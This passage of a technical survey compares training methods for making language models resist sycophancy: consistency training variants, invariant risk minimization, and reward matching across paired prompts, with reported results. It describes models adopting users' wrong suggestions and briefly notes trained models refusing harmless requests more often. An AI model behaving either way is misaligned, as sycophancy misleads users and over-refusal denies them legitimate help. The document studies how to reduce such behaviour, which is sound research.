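Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, with BCT and ACT. They also tried DPO and supervised fine-tuning as alternatives. DPO used the model's response to the clean prompt as the preferred answer and its response to the framed prompt as the rejected one. The supervised fine-tuning used "stale" data, the responses that Chua and colleagues had collected from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

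In each cell, the first number is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion. The second is its accuracy on MMLU without suggestions.

| Model | Before training | Stale data | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
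| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

BCT and ACT raised resistance by 10 to 15 points in the Gemma models, usually with no loss of accuracy. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already resisted most suggestions, BCT raised resistance by about 3 points and ACT by less than 1, and both slightly reduced accuracy. On Gemma 2 2B, ACT reached 64% and patching reached 86%, so ACT achieved only part of the benefit that matching activations can bring.

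Stale data did the most damage to the strongest model, cutting its MMLU accuracy by 24 points. A model that learns to imitate a much weaker one can pick up the weaker model's mistakes as well as its resistance to suggestions. BCT avoids this by training the model on its own responses. These responses also reflect the developers' current guidelines, whereas an old dataset may reflect guidelines they have since changed.

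DPO was the most effective method for the smallest model but made Gemini 2.5 Flash 13 points less resistant. This may be because Gemini usually gave the same answer to both prompts. Many preferred and rejected responses would then have differed only in wording, which teaches the model nothing useful about suggestions.

BCT and ACT also change a model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, the distance between its activations on clean and framed prompts grew. ACT reduced that distance but hardly changed the BCT loss.

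Irpan and colleagues point out that both methods assume the model already behaves well on clean prompts. If it doesn't, training can make it consistently wrong. Africa and Mani (2026) report in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that such training can even amplify sycophancy. People still have to choose the clean prompts, the cues and the filters that remove bad examples. Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much of the prompt. Their tests may have missed this because the user's suggestions were always wrong.

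### Matching attention and MLP layers

Each layer of a language model has two main parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). In attention, each token draws information from earlier tokens. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each giving the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1. The MLP, a small neural network, then processes each token separately. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method for each part.

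Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares how each head distributes its weights on the clean and framed prompts. For every token that the prompts share, it measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q),

where P and Q are the two sets of weights and D is the KL divergence. Unlike KL divergence, it is the same in both directions and always finite. The loss is its average over all tokens, heads and layers. If a suggestion makes a head look at option B more than it otherwise would, training shifts the weight back.

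MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the values inside the MLPs on the clean and framed prompts. Its loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the two lists of values, so it is zero when they point in the same direction. Gautam and colleagues kept the MLPs' own parameters fixed and trained only the attention part, so training could change these values only by changing which information reached the MLPs.

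They trained five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on 4,000 framed prompts, then measured how much more often the models chose a wrong option when given a suggestion. On one set of test questions, training with AttCT left an average of 2% of this effect, compared with 4% for ACT, 19% for MLPCT and 78% for BCT. Accuracy on MMLU changed little with any of the methods.

The weak result for BCT conflicts with the earlier studies. For example, Gautam and colleagues found that BCT left the effect of suggestions on Gemma 3 4B unchanged at 52 points on MMLU questions, whereas Irpan and colleagues used BCT to make the same model 12 points more resistant. Irpan and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each method, and Chua and colleagues used more than twice as many framed prompts. BCT may have needed more training than Gautam and colleagues gave it.

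None of the methods worked well across models on another test, in which the model answers opinion questions from users whose views it can infer. A score of 50% would mean no sycophancy. The five models scored between 88% and 94% before training, and between 74% and 93% afterwards in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and method. The exception was BCT on Gemma 3 27B, at 46%. So training models to disregard an explicit suggestion on a multiple-choice question did little to stop most of them from matching a user's opinions.

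ACT, AttCT and MLPCT appear to change a model's internals in much the same way. In Gemma 3 4B, all three shifted the activations in similar directions, while BCT shifted them in a different one. For questions where the original model gave the suggested wrong answer and the ACT-trained model gave the right one, Gautam and colleagues copied the trained model's activations at a single layer into the original. The original model then answered 78% of these questions correctly. Training with two methods, in turn or together, did not consistently improve on the better one alone.

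### Learning from responses to the framed prompt

BCT trains on a fixed set of responses to clean prompts, so the model gets no practice at recovering once it has started to follow a suggestion. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user claims that a leading expert considers saturated fat a risk factor for lung cancer. A Qwen model trained with BCT recalled the study that supports the right answer, high-dose beta-carotene supplements, but chose saturated fat because of the expert's supposed view.

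On-policy consistency training (OPCT) uses two copies of the model, called the student and the teacher. The student receives the framed prompt and writes a response. The teacher, whose parameters stay fixed, receives the clean prompt and calculates how probable each token of the student's response would have been. The training signal for token yₜ is

δₜ = log π_student(yₜ | earlier tokens, framed prompt) − log π_teacher(yₜ | earlier tokens, clean prompt).

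Suppose the student chooses the suggested option C, which it gave a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives 0.1. Then δ = log(0.6/0.1) ≈ 1.8, and training makes C less probable. If the student instead chooses D, which it gave a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives 0.8, then δ ≈ −1.0, and training makes D more probable. The student writes new responses at every step, so training acts on the mistakes it currently makes.

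Averaged over the student's responses, the sum of these terms is the KL divergence from the student's distribution to the teacher's. BCT minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction. The difference matters for errors that have become rare. Suppose the teacher chooses wrong option C in 0.1% of its responses to the clean prompt, and the student still chooses it in 5% of its responses to the framed one. If we group all the other answers together, BCT's divergence is about 0.05 and OPCT's is about 0.15. OPCT therefore penalizes the student more for giving answers that the teacher almost never gives.

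Han and colleagues compared OPCT with an offline version based on BCT on three open models, Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-30B and gpt-oss-20b. They trained the models on 14,222 pairs of prompts and tested them on 6,000 pairs based on other questions. On average, the models chose the user's wrong answer in 15.4% of cases before training, 11.2% after the offline version and 8.1% after OPCT.

Some of these choices are ordinary mistakes that the model would have made without the suggestion. Han and colleagues therefore also measured how much more often the model chose the wrong answer because of the suggestion. OPCT reduced this effect by 76% to 85%, depending on the model, and the offline version reduced it by 36% to 72%. OPCT hardly changed accuracy on clean questions.

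OPCT also preserved the models' other abilities better than offline training did. After offline training against sycophancy, gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 points on three tests covering science, mathematics and instruction following. After OPCT, it stayed within about 7 points of its original scores.

However, the offline version may have been at a disadvantage. Han and colleagues describe training it on framed prompts paired with the teacher's responses, and don't mention the ordinary instructions that Chua and colleagues mixed in to preserve other abilities. In the sycophancy experiments, the teacher also wrote only one response per clean question, while the student in OPCT wrote four per framed prompt.

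OPCT takes far more computation. The three sycophancy runs took about 48 hours and cost about $50 in total. Six offline runs took about 2.5 hours and cost about $9, including the time to generate the data.

The method also needs a teacher that answers well. The teacher is the same model with a different prompt, so it adds no knowledge. If no available prompt makes it answer correctly, its probabilities are a poor training target. One published training example may illustrate this. The teacher sees only the clean question but chooses the option that the user suggests to the student. That option should be wrong, given how the dataset was designed, and if it is, training would reward the student for a wrong answer.

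Imran and colleagues take a different approach with rate-matching consistency training (RMCT). It uses reinforcement learning to match how often the model gives the suggested answer, and leaves the rest of the response free. The model writes 128 responses to each version of a question. Let p be the share of framed responses that give the suggested answer and q the share of clean responses that give it. The reward for a framed response is

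r = −(p − q)(T − p),

where T is 1 if that response gives the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. With p = 0.40 and q = 0.05, a response that follows the suggestion earns −0.21 and any other earns +0.14. When the two rates are equal, every reward is zero.

This reward doesn't penalize a model for mentioning the suggestion in its reasoning. When a cue not used in training switched their answers, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b mentioned it about as often after RMCT as before, or more often. RMCT reduced the influence of the trained cue less than BCT did. On the untrained cues, the two methods were equally effective in Llama, but only RMCT improved gpt-oss-20b on average. RMCT needed 64 training questions, compared with at least 2,000 for BCT, but it required more than 16,000 responses to them.

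### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what developers need access to and where the computation goes.

| Method | What training matches | Access needed | Main cost | Side effects in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | The whole response | Sampling and fine-tuning | One saved response per clean prompt | Fewer mentions of cues; large losses on other tests in one model |
| ACT | Residual stream | Internal activations | Processing both prompts, with no responses to generate | Small accuracy losses in some models |
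| AttCT and MLPCT | Attention weights or MLP values | Internal activations | As for ACT | Little change in accuracy |
| OPCT | Probability of each token | Sampling, token probabilities and fine-tuning | New responses at every step | Losses of up to about 7 points on other tests in one model |
| RMCT | How often the model gives the suggested answer | Sampling and reinforcement learning | Many responses per prompt | A preference for one answer letter in one model |

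In a post about their work, Irpan, Turner and colleagues recommend BCT because it fits easily into existing training. Gautam, Shah and colleagues suggest matching internal values when the problem comes from text added to a prompt, and matching outputs when the problem develops during a response. Several of these methods also make models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests, though some of the resulting models refuse harmless requests more often.

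Results from separate studies are hard to compare, because each used its own models, data and settings. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT on the same 1,213 questions. They measured how often a wrong suggestion led a model to abandon a right answer. The methods ranked differently in the two models. In Gemma, BCT and RMCT removed at least three quarters of this effect, while ACT and AttCT removed about half. In Llama, RMCT removed nearly all of it and BCT removed the least.

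Part of RMCT's success in Gemma came from a bias toward option D. The trained model chose D on 54% of clean questions, and a model that favours D will resist suggestions of A, B and C regardless of what it has learned about users. In Llama, RMCT still did best on cues not used in training after Gupta and colleagues corrected for such biases.

The position of the suggestion mattered more than its wording. Gupta and colleagues always put the suggestion before the question during training. When they tested with it at the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of its effect in both models, and Llama followed wrong suggestions more after BCT than before it. The original version of BCT varies the suggestion's position during training, which changes the positions at which the model resists it.

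Training also left much of the mechanism behind the problem in place. Gupta and colleagues had identified a few attention heads that carry a suggestion's influence to the model's answer. They found that replacing these heads' activations in the trained models with those from the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that suggestions still caused. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads corrected at most 12%.

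Training reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues tested this on questions that the models got wrong on their own, suggesting either the right option or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. Afterwards, they followed both far less often. Depending on the method, the drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones. All four training objectives favour this result, because a model can minimize each of them by ignoring the suggestion altogether.

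## Invariant risk minimization and equal rewards across framings

BCT and ACT take their target from the model itself, so they can't distinguish a helpful suggestion from a misleading one. Two other approaches use information from outside the model. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses labelled data to identify which cues are unreliable, while reward matching uses a reward model, which scores responses, to compare a model's answers to paired prompts.

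### One predictor for every environment

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, start with a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most photos of cows show green pasture and most photos of camels show desert, so a classifier can do well in training by relying on the landscape and then fail on a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows in photos from one country stand in pasture, compared with 90% in photos from another, that variation is a sign that the landscape is an unreliable cue. Developers usually shuffle all their data together, which hides the variation, so Arjovsky and colleagues keep the photos from each country apart as separate environments.

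They divide the predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns each input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Training looks for features for which one classifier is the best possible in every environment:

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), provided that w minimizes Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) in each environment e,

where Rᵉ is the average loss, or risk, in environment e. Suppose that users are right 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another. If the features include the user's opinion, the best classifier for the first environment trusts users more than the best classifier for the second. No single classifier is best in both, so training has to remove the opinion from the features.

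The IRM condition differs from requiring the same stance on a clean and a framed prompt. In principle, it lets a model keep using a cue that is consistently informative. For example, a predictor could rely on users' opinions and still satisfy the condition if users were equally reliable in every environment.

The exact problem is hard to solve, because testing any set of features means finding the best classifier for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1, with the loss

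L(Φ) = Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

Here Φ produces the prediction itself, and w is a number that multiplies it. The first term is the ordinary loss. The derivative in the second term measures how the loss in one environment would change if every prediction became slightly stronger. It is zero when the predictions have the best strength for that environment. Squaring it penalizes predictions that are too strong or too weak, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

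For example, let +1 stand for yes and −1 for no, and let the loss be half the squared error. One model predicts 0.7 times the user's opinion. Another predicts 0.5 times the answer its own evidence supports, which is right 75% of the time in both environments.

| | Copies the user | Uses its own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss where users are right 80% of the time | 0.325 | 0.375 |
| Loss where users are right 90% of the time | 0.185 | 0.375 |
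| Derivative where users are right 80% of the time | +0.07 | 0 |
| Derivative where users are right 90% of the time | −0.07 | 0 |
| Total with no penalty (λ = 0) | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Total with λ = 100 | 1.49 | 0.75 |

The best strength for copying is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so 0.7 is too strong in the first and too weak in the second. Ordinary training selects the model that copies the user, but when λ is above about 25, the model that uses its own evidence has the lower total.

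### The coloured digits as a user's opinion

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on images of handwritten digits. The label showed whether the digit was 0–4 or 5–9, and they flipped 25% of the labels at random. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

The experiment has the same structure as a question that comes with a user's opinion. The label corresponds to the right answer, the digit's shape to the model's own evidence, and the colour to the user's opinion. The evidence points to the right answer 75% of the time. The opinion is right more often than that in training but usually wrong in the test.

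| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without using colour | 75% | 75% |

The ordinary model mostly copied the "user" and did much worse than guessing once the user was usually wrong. The model trained with IRMv1 was less accurate in training than the ordinary model, but it kept most of that accuracy in the test.

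Removing the colour worked even better. Developers who train models to resist stated opinions can often do something similar by deleting the opinion or, as Wei and colleagues did, assigning it at random. IRM would be more useful for real conversations, where opinions are hard to separate from the rest of the text and some groups of users are more reliable than others.

The good result also depended on careful tuning. *Fishr* (2021) reports that the settings came from 50 random trials and included a penalty weight of about 91,257. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020) reports that the original version worked only when the penalty's weight jumped at certain points in training. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues report in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that the settings were chosen using accuracy on the test environment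 as well as the training ones. Developers who want a model to resist unfamiliar framings can't tune it on those framings in advance.

### Why IRM can fail

With too few environments, a model can satisfy the IRM condition and still use misleading cues. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed the case where the features follow normal distributions and the predictor is linear. They proved that IRM then finds the right predictor only when there are more environments than misleading features. The coloured digits met this requirement, with two environments and one misleading feature.

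To see why the number of environments matters, suppose prompts contain two misleading cues, the user's opinion and a flattering tone. The opinion is a strong cue in one environment and a weak one in the other, and the reverse is true of the tone. A model can add the two cues to get a combined cue that is equally strong in both environments. This combined cue satisfies the IRM condition and lowers the training loss, but it may fail in a third environment. Real prompts could contain dozens of such cues, and developers would then need dozens of suitably different environments.

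More environments may not be enough for flexible models such as neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that ignores misleading features on nearly all the training data but uses them on inputs unlike that data. This barely increases the penalty, because it affects so few training examples. If the misleading features reverse their relationship with the label at test time, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. The proof shows that such predictors exist and look nearly optimal in training, but it does not show how often training would find one.

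Another problem is the gap between IRMv1 and the ideal form of IRM it approximates. Kamath and colleagues studied a version of the coloured digits with just two inputs, which can again stand for the model's evidence and the user's opinion. In their example, the evidence is right 90% of the time. Users are right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test. The table compares ordinary training, ideal IRM, and IRMv1 with a penalty so strong that every derivative must be zero.

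| | Ordinary training | Ideal IRM | Practical IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction when evidence and user both favour yes | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Prediction when evidence favours yes and user favours no | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Loss where users are right 80% of the time | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss where users are right 75% of the time | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Loss where users are right 10% of the time | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

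Although the ideal form ignores the user, the practical version relies on the user even more than ordinary training does. Where users are right 80% of the time, the best predictions are about 0.95 when the user agrees with the evidence and 0.38 when they disagree. The practical version is slightly too confident in the first case and too cautious in the second. The penalty is still zero because the derivative is a single number summed over all cases, so these errors cancel.

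Adding more environments in which users are right at least 72% of the time produces the same predictor. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these rates, the practical version of invariant risk minimization did about as well as ordinary training, rather than worse. Imperfect training therefore made the failure less severe.

Kamath and colleagues also found that the strict condition is fragile. In one example with three environments, it produced a good predictor when the rates were exact. When the rates changed by half a percentage point or less, as they might from random sampling, the only predictor that met the condition output zero for every question. A moderate penalty may tolerate such noise, but they knew of no principled way to choose its weight.

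Besides having these weaknesses, IRM does not usually work in practice. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven image datasets, each containing several environments, such as photos and drawings of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on the original IRM paper, hid one environment at a time for testing, gave every method the same number of attempts to find good settings, and trained 45,900 neural networks in all. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the best published results.

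*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports later results for five of these datasets. Ordinary training averaged 63.3% accuracy and IRM 61.6%. IRM was ahead on two datasets, by 1.0 and 1.5 points, but its largest deficit was 7 points. Ordinary training is therefore the baseline to beat, including in any future test of IRM on users' opinions.

### Invariance across contexts in language models

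Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Language Modeling*, adapted IRM to two small language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which they trained to predict missing words. They used IRM-games, a variant with no penalty term. Each environment has its own output layer, called a head, on top of a shared model, and the prediction is the average over all heads. Training alternates between environments, and text from each one updates only the shared model and that environment's head. In theory, this process settles on a predictor that is optimal for all the environments at once.

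In one experiment, Peyrard and colleagues used training data that was half clean Wikipedia articles and half Wikipedia pages with their HTML code. They then measured perplexity on clean articles, which is lower when a model predicts words better. DistilBERT's perplexity was 4.43 with invariant training and 4.71 with ordinary training, and RoBERTa's was 3.66 and 3.93, respectively. Models with several heads that did not take turns in the same way fell in between.

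In a second experiment, closer to the problem of framing, Peyrard and colleagues swapped gendered words, such as "he" and "she", in part of the data and left the rest unchanged. Ordinary training was best at removing the models' preference for one gender when the two parts were the same size. Invariant training worked just as well when the swapped part was a tenth the size of the unchanged part. If this carried over to opinions, developers might not need equal numbers of prompts in which users are right and wrong.

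The gains were smaller with natural environments. After training with the method on 11 kinds of text, such as news and film subtitles, DistilBERT had a perplexity of 30.32 on nine other kinds, compared with 31.52 after ordinary training. Its average score on a set of language-understanding tasks was only slightly higher, at 72.45 compared with 72.12. Peyrard and colleagues say that the choice of environments determines which correlations the method removes, and that they don't know how to choose environments for a given task.

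None of these studies applied IRM to a model's stances or to users' opinions. The comparison between coloured digits and opinions is therefore an analogy, with no direct evidence that IRM would reduce sycophancy in a modern chatbot.

Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, acknowledges that the evidence for IRM's superiority over ordinary training was limited. One reason is that a label such as "cow" reveals little about how a model reached it. Language models can write out their reasoning, so Lopez-Paz suggests looking for what stays constant across their answers:

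1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer to a question.
2. Have it answer the question from each perspective.
3. Give it all the answers and ask what they have in common.
4. Optionally, fine-tune the model to give this common answer to the original question.

Given a list of symptoms, for example, the model could answer as a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. A majority vote over repeated answers to one prompt would not vary the context this way. If the answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer. If there are too many perspectives, what they share may be too vague to be useful. For questions of value, Lopez-Paz points to a different method, which simulates people with a range of views and preserves their disagreements.

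Lopez-Paz reports no experiments with this proposal and acknowledges that the contexts of a single model are not independent sources. Comparing them can reveal the effects of framing but not errors that run through all the training data. For example, a model that learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia may say so whether it answers as a geographer, a historian or a travel agent. Fine-tuning on the common answer would then reinforce the error. Finding it would require other models, a search of outside documents, or experiments in the world.

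### Matching rewards across paired prompts

Reinforcement learning lets researchers compare the quality of two answers without requiring the same wording. Demir and colleagues developed this approach for prompts that differ in race or gender. Their dataset contains 2,582 pairs in three groups.

| Label | Pairs | Example | Desired responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Cooking instructions for a Black or white user | Same content and tone |
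| Dependent | 379 | Notable female or male filmmakers | Different where the attribute matters |
| Agnostic | 466 | Advice before a blind date | Either approach is acceptable |

One language model created the pairs and another labelled them, following a policy that Demir and colleagues had developed with domain experts.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can make responses to such pairs diverge, because the reward model's scores depend on race and gender. Demir and colleagues scored identical responses under both versions of a prompt and found that scores averaged about 0.24 points higher under the white or male version. This constant difference has no effect on GRPO, which compares only responses to the same prompt. But responses also scored higher under the version they were generated from, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. GRPO therefore encourages the model to tailor its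 responses to each group.

Demir and colleagues tested four ways to counter this. In the formulas below, x and x′ are the two prompts, y and y′ are responses to them, and r(x, y) is the reward for response y under prompt x. The function τ swaps demographic words in a response, such as "she" and "he".

*Response Matching* adds a penalty to the GRPO loss:

L = L_GRPO + λ · average over t of JSD(qₜ, q′ₜ),

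where qₜ and q′ₜ are the model's probabilities for the next token under the two prompts, after the same partial response. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This penalizes even harmless differences, such as a change of pronoun.

*Reward Symmetrization* scores each response under both prompts and uses the average:

r_pair = ½[r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))].

A response that suits only one group loses some of its reward, but a response scoring 10 and 2 still beats one scoring 5 and 5.

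*Reward Expectation Matching* penalizes the difference between the mean rewards for the two prompts, μ and μ′:

L = ½(μ − μ′)².

*Transformed Reward Expectation Matching* compares both sets of responses under the same prompt, and then does so again under the other prompt:

L = ½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²,

where E stands for the mean over the model's responses.

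Suppose that three responses to prompt A earn 9, 7 and 5, and three responses to prompt B earn 6, 5 and 4. The means are 7 and 5, so the loss for Reward Expectation Matching is ½ × 2² = 2. To reduce it, Demir and colleagues adjust the standardized reward that GRPO gives each response. For prompt A, the adjusted reward is

standardized reward − α(m − m_B)(r − m),

where r is the response's original reward, m is the mean of the other rewards for prompt A, and m_B is the mean for prompt B. The best response to A has r = 9 and m = 6, so with α = 0.1 its reward falls by 0.1 × (6 − 5) × (9 − 6) = 0.3. The same calculation for prompt B swaps the roles of A and B.

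| | Original rewards | Standardized rewards | Adjusted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 9, 7, 5 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 | +0.92, 0, −0.32 |
| Prompt B | 6, 5, 4 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 | +1.60, 0, −1.45 |

Training still favours the better responses to each prompt, but it now puts more weight on improving the responses to B. The gap closes partly because the responses to A improve less than they otherwise would.

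This is a mistake if the responses to A and B are equally good and the reward model simply gives higher scores under prompt A. The transformed version avoids the problem because it compares both sets of responses under the same prompt, so any constant that the reward model adds to every score under that prompt cancels out. If the responses to B also average 7 when rewritten for A and scored under prompt A, the gap under that prompt is zero.

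### Results when the difference matters and when it doesn't

Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts that don't mention people. They then trained copies of it with GRPO on invariant pairs, with and without the four methods. Three language models judged whether a response's advice, tone and assumptions about ability would stay the same for the other group, and whether it contained unnecessary comments about race or gender.

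Ordinary GRPO made responses more helpful but scored lowest on all four criteria. The transformed version of reward matching scored highest, and its remaining failures were mostly unnecessary comments or disclaimers. All the methods were about as helpful as ordinary GRPO on prompts that don't mention race or gender.

Response Matching did well on multiple-choice tests of bias but much less well in open-ended responses. When users asked how to reach a long-term savings goal, the trained model gave a white user general financial advice but directed a Black user to Black-led institutions and community programmes. Each token's probabilities were similar, but small differences still built up over a long response, and a test that records only the model's final choice would not detect this.

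None of the methods kept the model as even-handed as it was before reinforcement learning. They slowed the growth of bias without stopping it.

To handle differences that matter, Demir and colleagues trained on a mixture of invariant pairs, dependent pairs and prompts that don't mention people. They applied Reward Symmetrization or the transformed version only to the invariant pairs and used the ordinary reward for everything else. The judges' scores on dependent pairs fell with ordinary GRPO but stayed close to their starting level with Reward Symmetrization and the transformed version. Models trained with these two methods also used relevant demographic information about as much as the ordinary GRPO model did.

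Results were less favourable on a multiple-choice test. On questions where the right answer depends on treating groups differently, accuracy rose with ordinary GRPO and Reward Symmetrization, but the transformed version stayed less accurate than both. On questions that require equal treatment, the transformed version kept its early accuracy while the other two lost some. Reward matching may therefore have made the model somewhat too reluctant to distinguish between groups, even though developers applied it only where the difference was irrelevant. On a separate test of yes/no decisions, the gap between groups grew equally under all three methods.

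The judges' scores are also noisy. Chance-corrected agreement between judges was only fair (0.26 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect), although averaging over many responses reduces the noise.

All these pairs vary race and gender, so the results don't show that reward matching reduces sycophancy. Applying it to opinions would also require a new version of τ. Suppose one user thinks the basil needs water and another thinks it doesn't. The replies "You're right, it needs water" and "Actually, it does need water" express the same stance, but a fixed list of word swaps can't turn one into the other.

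### What each approach needs

IRM, reward matching and self-matching methods such as BCT depend on different sources of information.

| Approach | What developers must supply | Main risk for stances |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | Correct labels and environments in which misleading cues vary in reliability | Cues that look reliable in every training environment remain |
| Reward matching | A sound reward model and pairs whose difference is irrelevant | The model learns the reward model's preferences |
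| Self-matching | Clean prompts and the model's own responses or activations | The model's errors carry over to framed prompts |

IRM can tolerate some random mistakes in the labels. In the coloured-digits experiment, a quarter of the labels were wrong in every environment. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If labellers share the users' misconceptions in every environment, the users' opinions will reliably predict the labels, and IRM will not stop the model from relying on them.

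Reward matching doesn't need a correct answer for each question, but equal rewards don't guarantee equal stances. Demir and colleagues note that reward models often favour responses that match the user's views. Suppose a reward model gives 8 points to any response that agrees with the user and 3 to any that disagrees. A model that answers "Canberra" to one user and "Sydney" to another, matching each user's opinion, has a mean reward of 8 in both cases, so there is no difference for Reward Expectation Matching to correct. The transformed version would detect a gap of 5 points, because each response would score only 3 under the other user's prompt, but it couldn't identify which city is right.

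Self-matching needs no labels or reward model, so it is the easiest approach to use on questions without an agreed answer. But it has no outside check on the model's errors.

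## Choosing which answer to hold fixed, and how errors get locked in

Training a model to answer the same way across framings requires choosing which answer to keep. BCT and ACT use whatever the model does without the framing. Developers could instead use the answer the model gives most often across framings, a stronger model's answer, or a label that someone has checked. The choice matters most when the model's answers differ between framings, because training will then replace some of them with others.

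### Four targets for two questions

Suppose that a model answers two questions in five versions each. The right answers are Canberra and Venus.

| Version | What is the capital of Australia? | Which planet is hottest? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | Sydney | Venus |
| Different wording | Canberra | Mercury |
| Presented as an exam question | Canberra | Venus |
| Asked on behalf of a child | Canberra | Mercury |
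| User suggests the wrong answer | Sydney | Mercury |

The model is right in three versions of the first question and two versions of the second. The next table shows how many answers would be right if training made the model give the target answer in every version.

| Target | Capital of Australia | Hottest planet | Right answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3 right | 2 right | 5 |
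| Clean answer | Sydney, 0 right | Venus, 5 right | 5 |
| Majority across versions | Canberra, 5 right | Mercury, 0 right | 5 |
| Stronger model that knows both answers | Canberra, 5 right | Venus, 5 right | 10 |
| Verified label | Canberra, 5 right | Venus, 5 right | 10 |

Training on the clean answer fixes the question about planets but makes the model answer Sydney in every version of the other question, including the three it used to get right. Training on the majority answer fixes the Sydney error but locks in the wrong answer about planets. All four targets produce perfect invariance, and average accuracy stays at 50% with either the clean or the majority answer, so neither measure reveals the damage. A stronger model is a good source only if its answer is correct. If it also answers that Mercury is the hottest planet because it is closest to the Sun, training will spread that mistake.

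Taking the majority exaggerates whatever tendency the model already has. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model answers each version correctly with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The majority answer across five versions is then right 84% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, it is right only 32% of the time. Answers to real framings aren't independent, so the result also depends on which framings the developers include. For example, if three of the five prompts lean towards Mercury, the majority answer can be Mercury even when the model answers the other two differently.

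### When agreement can correct errors

Pres, Li and colleagues make the general case for consistency in *Position*. They argue that some failures can't be detected from a single response. For example, a reply that agrees with the user may look reasonable until someone compares it with the reply to a user who holds the opposite view. They also argue that judging whether two answers agree is easier than writing the right answer, so language models can do much of the judging.

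Their proposal amounts to minimizing

ordinary loss + λ × share of related prompts that receive inconsistent answers,

where λ sets the weight of consistency. The ordinary loss uses true labels or rewards from outside the model, or keeps the model close to its starting point. Pres, Li and colleagues include it because a model could otherwise satisfy the consistency term with useless answers, for example by being too cautious to contradict itself. They also acknowledge that consistency may make a model too rigid, and leave open when this would happen.

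Their definition of consistency also requires a model that accepts a statement to reject statements that contradict it. This requirement can expose errors that reframing a question can't. For example, a model might name Sydney as Australia's capital in every framing but also know that the country's parliament meets in Canberra. The conflict is a sign that something is wrong, but consistency alone doesn't determine which belief should change.

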